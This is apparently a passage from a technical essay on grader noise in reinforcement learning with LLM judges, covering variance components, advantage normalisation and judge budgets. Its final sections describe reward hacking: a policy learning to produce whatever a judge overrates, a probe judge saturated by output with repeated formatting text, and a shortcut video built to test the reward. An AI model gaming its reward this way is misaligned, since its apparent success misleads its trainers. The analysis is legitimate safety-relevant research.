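In the running example with four rollouts, this is 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525, compared with 2.10 for a raw score. Real differences between rollouts account for 57 percent of it, as they did when we compared two rollouts, and that share stays the same for larger groups.

Centring also spreads each grading error over the group. In a group of four, an error that raises one rollout's score by a point raises its advantage by 0.75 and lowers the other three advantages by 0.25 each. A good answer's advantage can therefore fall because the judge overrated another answer in the group.

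### One grader per group or one per rollout

If a team sends each rollout to a different judge, subtracting the group mean no longer removes the judges' leniency, and the signal share falls from 0.57 to 0.40/1.10 = 0.36. The team would need two or three different judges on every rollout to match the precision of one shared judge.

In *CyclicJudge*, rotating judges was the best use of a fixed number of calls for measuring a policy's average score. Rotation can steady that average over many prompts but still add noise within each group of rollouts used for training. Suppose four judges differ only in general leniency, by +0.6, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, and each scores one of four rollouts that all deserve a 7. The scores are 7.6, 7.2, 6.8 and 6.4. Their average is correct, but each rollout's advantage equals its judge's leniency, so training would favour the first answer only because of who marked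 it. This is an inference from the algebra, not the result of a training experiment. If judges are assigned at random, the false preferences cancel over many groups, so we would expect rotation to slow training more than to teach the policy the wrong thing.

Subtracting each judge's known average leniency would help, but it would remove only σ²(g). The judges' leniency towards particular prompts would remain, and the signal share would be 0.40/0.85 = 0.47. Changing judges only between prompts is simpler.

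### When every rollout is equally good

Dividing by the standard deviation puts all groups on the same scale, so a group whose rewards range from 2 to 9 and one whose rewards range from 6.9 to 7.1 produce advantages of similar size. This helps if the range is narrow because the grader uses little of the scale. But if the four answers are equally good, the whole range is grader error, and the division enlarges it to the size of a real difference.

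In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) gives an example with pass/fail rewards in which eight rollouts are all correct but the grader wrongly fails one. The average reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the failed rollout gets an advantage of −2.47 and the others get +0.35 each. The penalty for this grading error is more than twice as large as the −0.94 that each real failure would get in a group with four real successes and four real failures.

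Such groups are common even with a fairly accurate grader. If the grader independently fails each correct rollout with probability q, an all-correct group shows a false difference with probability

1 − (1 − q)^G − q^G

If a grader independently marks each correct rollout wrong with probability q, it creates a false difference in a group of eight correct rollouts 15 percent of the time when q is 0.02 and 57 percent of the time when q is 0.10. In Sakib's training runs with q = 0.10, the grader created a false difference in 2,080 of 3,726 all-correct groups, or 56 percent.

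The problem grows as a policy becomes more consistent. Suppose σ²(r:p) in the running example falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while the error variance stays at 0.30. In units of the group's standard deviation, the typical real difference shrinks from about 0.76 to 0.50, and the typical error grows from 0.65 to 0.87. The error grows only because it is divided by the group's standard deviation, which has shrunk.

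Most systems add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Sakib's value is 0.0001, far too small to prevent this effect. A team that knows its error variance could instead set a lower limit on the divisor, close to the standard deviation of the error, which is 0.55 points in the running example. Groups whose scores vary by less than the grader's noise would then produce small advantages.

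### More calls or more rollouts

A larger budget can pay for more rollouts or for more grader calls on each one. There is a simple rule for a team that wants to estimate a prompt's average reward under one fixed grader, for example to judge its difficulty. With nr rollouts and nk calls on each, the variance of the estimate is

[σ²(r:p) + σ²(rg:p)]/nr + σ²(e)/(nr·nk)

The component σ²(pg) is absent because this grader's leniency towards the prompt is part of what the team is estimating. If a rollout costs c(r) and a call costs c(k), the total cost is nr × [c(r) + nk·c(k)]. Multiplying the variance by the cost eliminates nr:

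[σ²(r:p) + σ²(rg:p) + σ²(e)/nk] × [c(r) + nk·c(k)]

For a given budget, the best nk makes this product as small as possible. Only two terms of the expanded product depend on nk. One is [σ²(r:p) + σ²(rg:p)]·c(k)·nk, which grows with nk, and the other is σ²(e)·c(r)/nk, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

nk = √( σ²(e)/[σ²(r:p) + σ²(rg:p)] × c(r)/c(k) )

If a rollout costs ten times as much as a call, the running example gives √(0.20/0.50 × 10) = 2. Here is the variance for a budget equal to the price of 120 calls, allowing fractional rollouts:

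| Calls per rollout | Rollouts | Variance of the prompt's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 0.061 |
| 4 | 8.6 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 0.079 |

Using one or four grader calls instead of two raises the variance by only 7 percent, so a rough estimate of the components is good enough. A second call is worthwhile only if a rollout costs more than five times as much as a call. With the components from Sunkavalli's essay study, where scores varied little across calls compared with across essays, the rule gives one call even when a rollout costs ten times as much as a call.

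Judging can take longer than generating rollouts. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, trained policies with a judge that gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on each rubric criterion. Judging took longer than any other stage they measured. Halving the number of criteria cut the median time of a training step by 24 to 29 percent, so judging must have taken about half of each step. When the ratio of rollout time to judging time is this low, the rule gives one judge call per rollout. If an agent works on a task for an hour before a judge reads the result, the ratio could be 100, and the rule would give six calls.

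The rule doesn't account for other graders, and it applies to a prompt's average, whereas training uses the differences between rollouts. In the running example, calling the same grader a second time raises the signal share within a group from 0.57 to 0.67, while calling two different graders once each raises it to 0.73.

It also takes the prompt as given, when the team could spend the money on more prompts. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, split the variance of the gradient, the direction in which a batch of rollouts moves the policy's weights. For a batch of B rollouts with m per prompt,

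Covariance of gradient = (within-prompt covariance)/B + m × (between-prompt covariance)/B

The first term depends only on the total number of rollouts. The second grows with m, because using more rollouts per prompt means the same total covers fewer prompts. In their measurements, eight rollouts per prompt gave a noisier gradient than one for the same total, and the gap was larger when the prompts came from several domains. But both conditions used baselines from eight additional rollouts per prompt, which did not count towards the total. Ordinary GRPO can't use a single rollout per prompt, because the rollout's reward would equal the group average, making its advantage zero.

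Choi and colleagues' own method samples two rollouts per prompt and predicts the baseline from the policy's internal activations. By the same algebra, a predicted baseline removes a grader's leniency only if the predictor has learned that leniency from earlier rewards. It should be able to do so if one grader scores every rollout, but not if the grader changes unpredictably from prompt to prompt.

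### From reward noise to the trained policy

Let A(i) be the advantage of rollout i, and let S(i) be the direction of change in the policy's weights that makes rollout i more likely. The gradient for a group is the average of A(i)·S(i), so its noise depends on how errors in the advantages combine with these directions. A less noisy gradient may or may not produce a better policy.

Sakib measured reward noise, gradient noise and the trained policy separately. A 2-billion-parameter model learned to handle customer requests in a simulated back office, where a program checked the final records. Sakib deliberately added errors to the program's results used in training. Each success had a 0.10 probability of being changed to a failure, but failures were never changed. In the independent design, errors were drawn separately for each of the eight rollouts in a group. In the paired design, the group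 shared one draw, so either all of its successes became failures or none did.

A shared draw resembles a shared grader, and it removes false differences in all-correct groups. None of the 3,989 such groups in the paired design had any. But when the error occurs in a group with both successes and failures, it also removes the real differences, because it sets every reward to zero instead of shifting all the scores by the same amount.

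Sakib proves that pairing lowers the variance of the gradient exactly when

E‖g(c)‖² < (1/G²) E Σ r(i)‖S(i) − S̄‖²

where g(c) is the group's gradient with error-free rewards, r(i) is 1 for a true success and 0 otherwise, and S̄ is the average of the S(i). The left side measures what is at stake when a shared error wipes out the whole group's gradient. The right side measures the noise from failing successes one at a time.

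The inequality can fail. In Sakib's counterexample, a policy picks a right or a wrong action with equal probability. Pairing lowers the variance of reward differences from 0.495 to 0.450 but more than doubles the variance of the gradient, from 0.0026 to 0.0058. Almost every group pushes the policy in the same direction, so losing a whole group changes the gradient more than losing single rollouts.

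Rollouts from a language model point in many more directions. At eight saved checkpoints of the back-office agent, the left side was 19 to 27 percent of the right, and pairing lowered gradient variance by 21 to 30 percent. The calculation covered every possible pattern of grading errors, but only for 64 sampled groups at each checkpoint.

Policies trained with and without pairing hardly differed. Sakib found that the success rate on validation tasks, averaged over the course of training, was 0.003 higher with pairing, with a 95 percent interval from −0.029 to +0.033. The final success rates were 89.4 percent with pairing and 88.0 percent without. Two runs with error-free rewards reached 89.9 percent, so grading errors on a tenth of the successes seem to have done little damage.

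With three runs per design, a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Repeating one run on different hardware changed its average success from 0.852 to 0.902, far more than the difference between designs. The checkpoints for the gradient measurements also came from runs with faulty tools rather than grading errors. The study therefore provides evidence of reduced gradient noise but does not establish whether the reduction improves learning.

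In another set of runs, tool calls failed at random, and 33 to 38 percent of the reward variance for a given task initially came from which calls failed. A G-study of graders would miss this source of luck. Even a consistent grader would give different scores to rollouts with different faults, and those differences would count as rollout variance, σ²(r:p), although the policy did not cause them. Giving all eight rollouts the same tool faults raised final success from 61.8 to 66.8 percent, and it improved in all three pairs of runs. Average success over the course of training improved in only two of the three pairs, which did not meet Sakib's preset criterion.

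### Rubric verdicts and saturated rewards

Judges that mark one criterion at a time can be very repeatable. Yazdani and colleagues collected three independent verdicts on each criterion from GPT-5.5, and on average 1.27 percent of verdicts disagreed with the majority. Two calls would therefore give different verdicts on the same criterion about 2.5 percent of the time.

Even this much noise amounts to about one stray verdict per group of eight rollouts graded on ten criteria. Within a group, 52 to 81 percent of the criteria got the same verdict for every rollout, so the advantages depended on the rest. If two rollouts differ on a single criterion, one stray verdict can create a tie or a false gap.

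Yazdani and colleagues propose estimating quality from the whole pattern of verdicts instead of the usual sum of points. Their statistical model gives each criterion a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it separates good answers from bad. When they repeated the verdicts, the share of rollout pairs that stayed untied and in the same order was 5.4 percentage points higher than with rubric points. Part of this gain comes from fewer ties.

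Yazdani and colleagues deliberately corrupted verdicts and compared the resulting advantages with those from clean verdicts. Their method did better than a simple count of satisfied criteria when the errors were concentrated on some of the criteria. The simple count did slightly better when the errors were spread evenly or when the judge was more lenient towards longer answers.

For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the new reward raised the average share of satisfied criteria by 1.7 points over ordinary GRPO. The differences for two other policies were −0.2 and +0.1. Each condition had only one training run, and the new reward differs from ordinary GRPO in much more than its response to noise, so these results can't show that steadier ordering caused the gain.

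A judge can also stop distinguishing between rollouts altogether. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same policy several times and changed only the judge. Some judges wrote out a verdict. Others were probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations after training on GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o also scored the final policies on 100 reserved questions:

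| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on stored answers | Average reward late in training | Standard deviation within groups | Final policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 8 billion parameters | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion parameters | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

An agreement score of 1 is perfect. The untrained policy scored 0.232. The larger probe agreed best with GPT-4o on stored answers but produced the worst policy of the three. Late in training, the probe gave nearly every rollout the maximum reward, so its scores within a group barely differed. Dividing by a standard deviation of 0.0005 would turn these small differences into full-sized advantages.

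Xie and colleagues suggest that this saturation explains the weaker policy. Their reward statistics come from only eight groups of four rollouts, all from the end of training. Saturation may have stopped the policy from improving, or it may have resulted from the policy learning to produce rollouts that the probe scored highly. They also did only one run per judge, although the 95 percent intervals for the two probes' policies barely overlap (0.573 to 0.708 and 0.432 to 0.575).

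The judge with written verdicts had three times the within-group standard deviation of the smaller probe, yet its policy scored no higher. More variation within groups is not automatically better, because the standard deviation includes the judge's errors.

### The reliability of a single training judge

In *EgoForge*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well their training judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with two other models. Their policy generates first-person videos of everyday tasks from a starting image and an instruction. GPT-5.5 scored six videos for each task, and training used the differences between the scores. For the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL also scored 300 videos, six for each of 50 tasks.

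The intraclass correlation was 0.60 for a single judge and 0.82 for the average of all three. This version of the coefficient corresponds to Φ across all the videos, so differences between tasks count as signal and general leniency counts as error. The comparable value in the running example is 1.40/2.10 = 0.67. None of these values is the within-group coefficient, because centring removes both the task differences and the leniency.

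The correlations between pairs of judges, which are unaffected by how lenient each judge is overall, averaged 0.77. If the judges' scores were equally spread out, the gap between 0.77 and 0.60 implies that differences in overall leniency accounted for about a fifth of the score variance.

They also report that all three judges picked the same best video out of six in 81.4 percent of tasks. This is surprisingly high, because with normally distributed scores, two judges whose scores correlated at 0.77 within a task would agree on the better of two videos only 78 percent of the time. The figure also can't be a share of 50 tasks, since 40 tasks would be 80 percent and 41 would be 82 percent. The reported figure suggests good agreement within tasks, but the within-task variance components would be better evidence.

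Retraining with a different judge tests the consequences more directly. Shen and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Qwen3-VL as the judge and compared the generated frames with real video, using a similarity score that was not part of the reward. The score was 58.9 before reward training, 61.25 after training with GPT-5.5 and 60.8 after training with Qwen3-VL, so Qwen3-VL produced about four-fifths of the gain from GPT-5.5. When they shuffled the rewards among the rollouts, which removes the signal, the score fell to 58.5, slightly below its value before reward training.

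Their results also include some evidence for scaling rewards within groups. Without this scaling, the similarity score was 60.1. Reward scales differed between tasks, and evening them out apparently helped more than amplifying noise in groups of similar videos hurt.

### Errors that a policy can learn

Variation between grader calls makes each update less accurate but does not bias updates in any consistent direction. A rollout scored too high on one call is no more likely to be scored too high on another, so these errors tend to cancel over many groups. Sakib's grading errors have a similar effect. Before division by the standard deviation, they shrink the expected gradient by a tenth but leave its direction unchanged.

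A single grader's leniency towards particular rollouts behaves differently, because the grader repeats it. In the running example, a rollout that scores one point above its group has a universe score that is, on average, 0.57 points above the group's. Another 0.14 points come from this grader's leniency, and 0.29 come from chance variation between calls. If the grader is lenient towards something the policy can control, such as confident wording, training will make it more common. Extra calls to the same grader don't prevent this. With unlimited calls, the chance variation averages out, but the grader's leniency accounts for 0.20 points instead of 0.14.

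This makes σ²(rg:p) more dangerous in training than its size suggests. A G-study measures it across a fixed set of rollouts, but the policy can learn to produce more of whatever the grader overrates. The larger probe in Xie and colleagues' study may be an example. It gave an average reward of 1.000, but GPT-4o gave the resulting policy only 0.506 on other questions. One response that GPT-4o scored at zero consisted partly of repeated formatting text.

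Changing judges between prompts, while keeping a single grader for each group, should make one judge's preferences harder to exploit, because a habit that raises one judge's scores would not raise the next judge's. This too is an inference from the algebra. Changing judges would not help with a bias that they all share.

Shen and colleagues tested for one such shortcut by building a video that repeated an image of the finished task. It scored 0.82 on resemblance to the goal but only 0.21 on whether events followed a plausible order. Its total reward was 0.44, below the median of 0.68 for generated videos. The test covers a shortcut they had thought of, but a policy in training can find others. Human ratings are a broader check, and their ratings of how well the videos followed the instructions rose from 3.94 to 4.75 out of 5.
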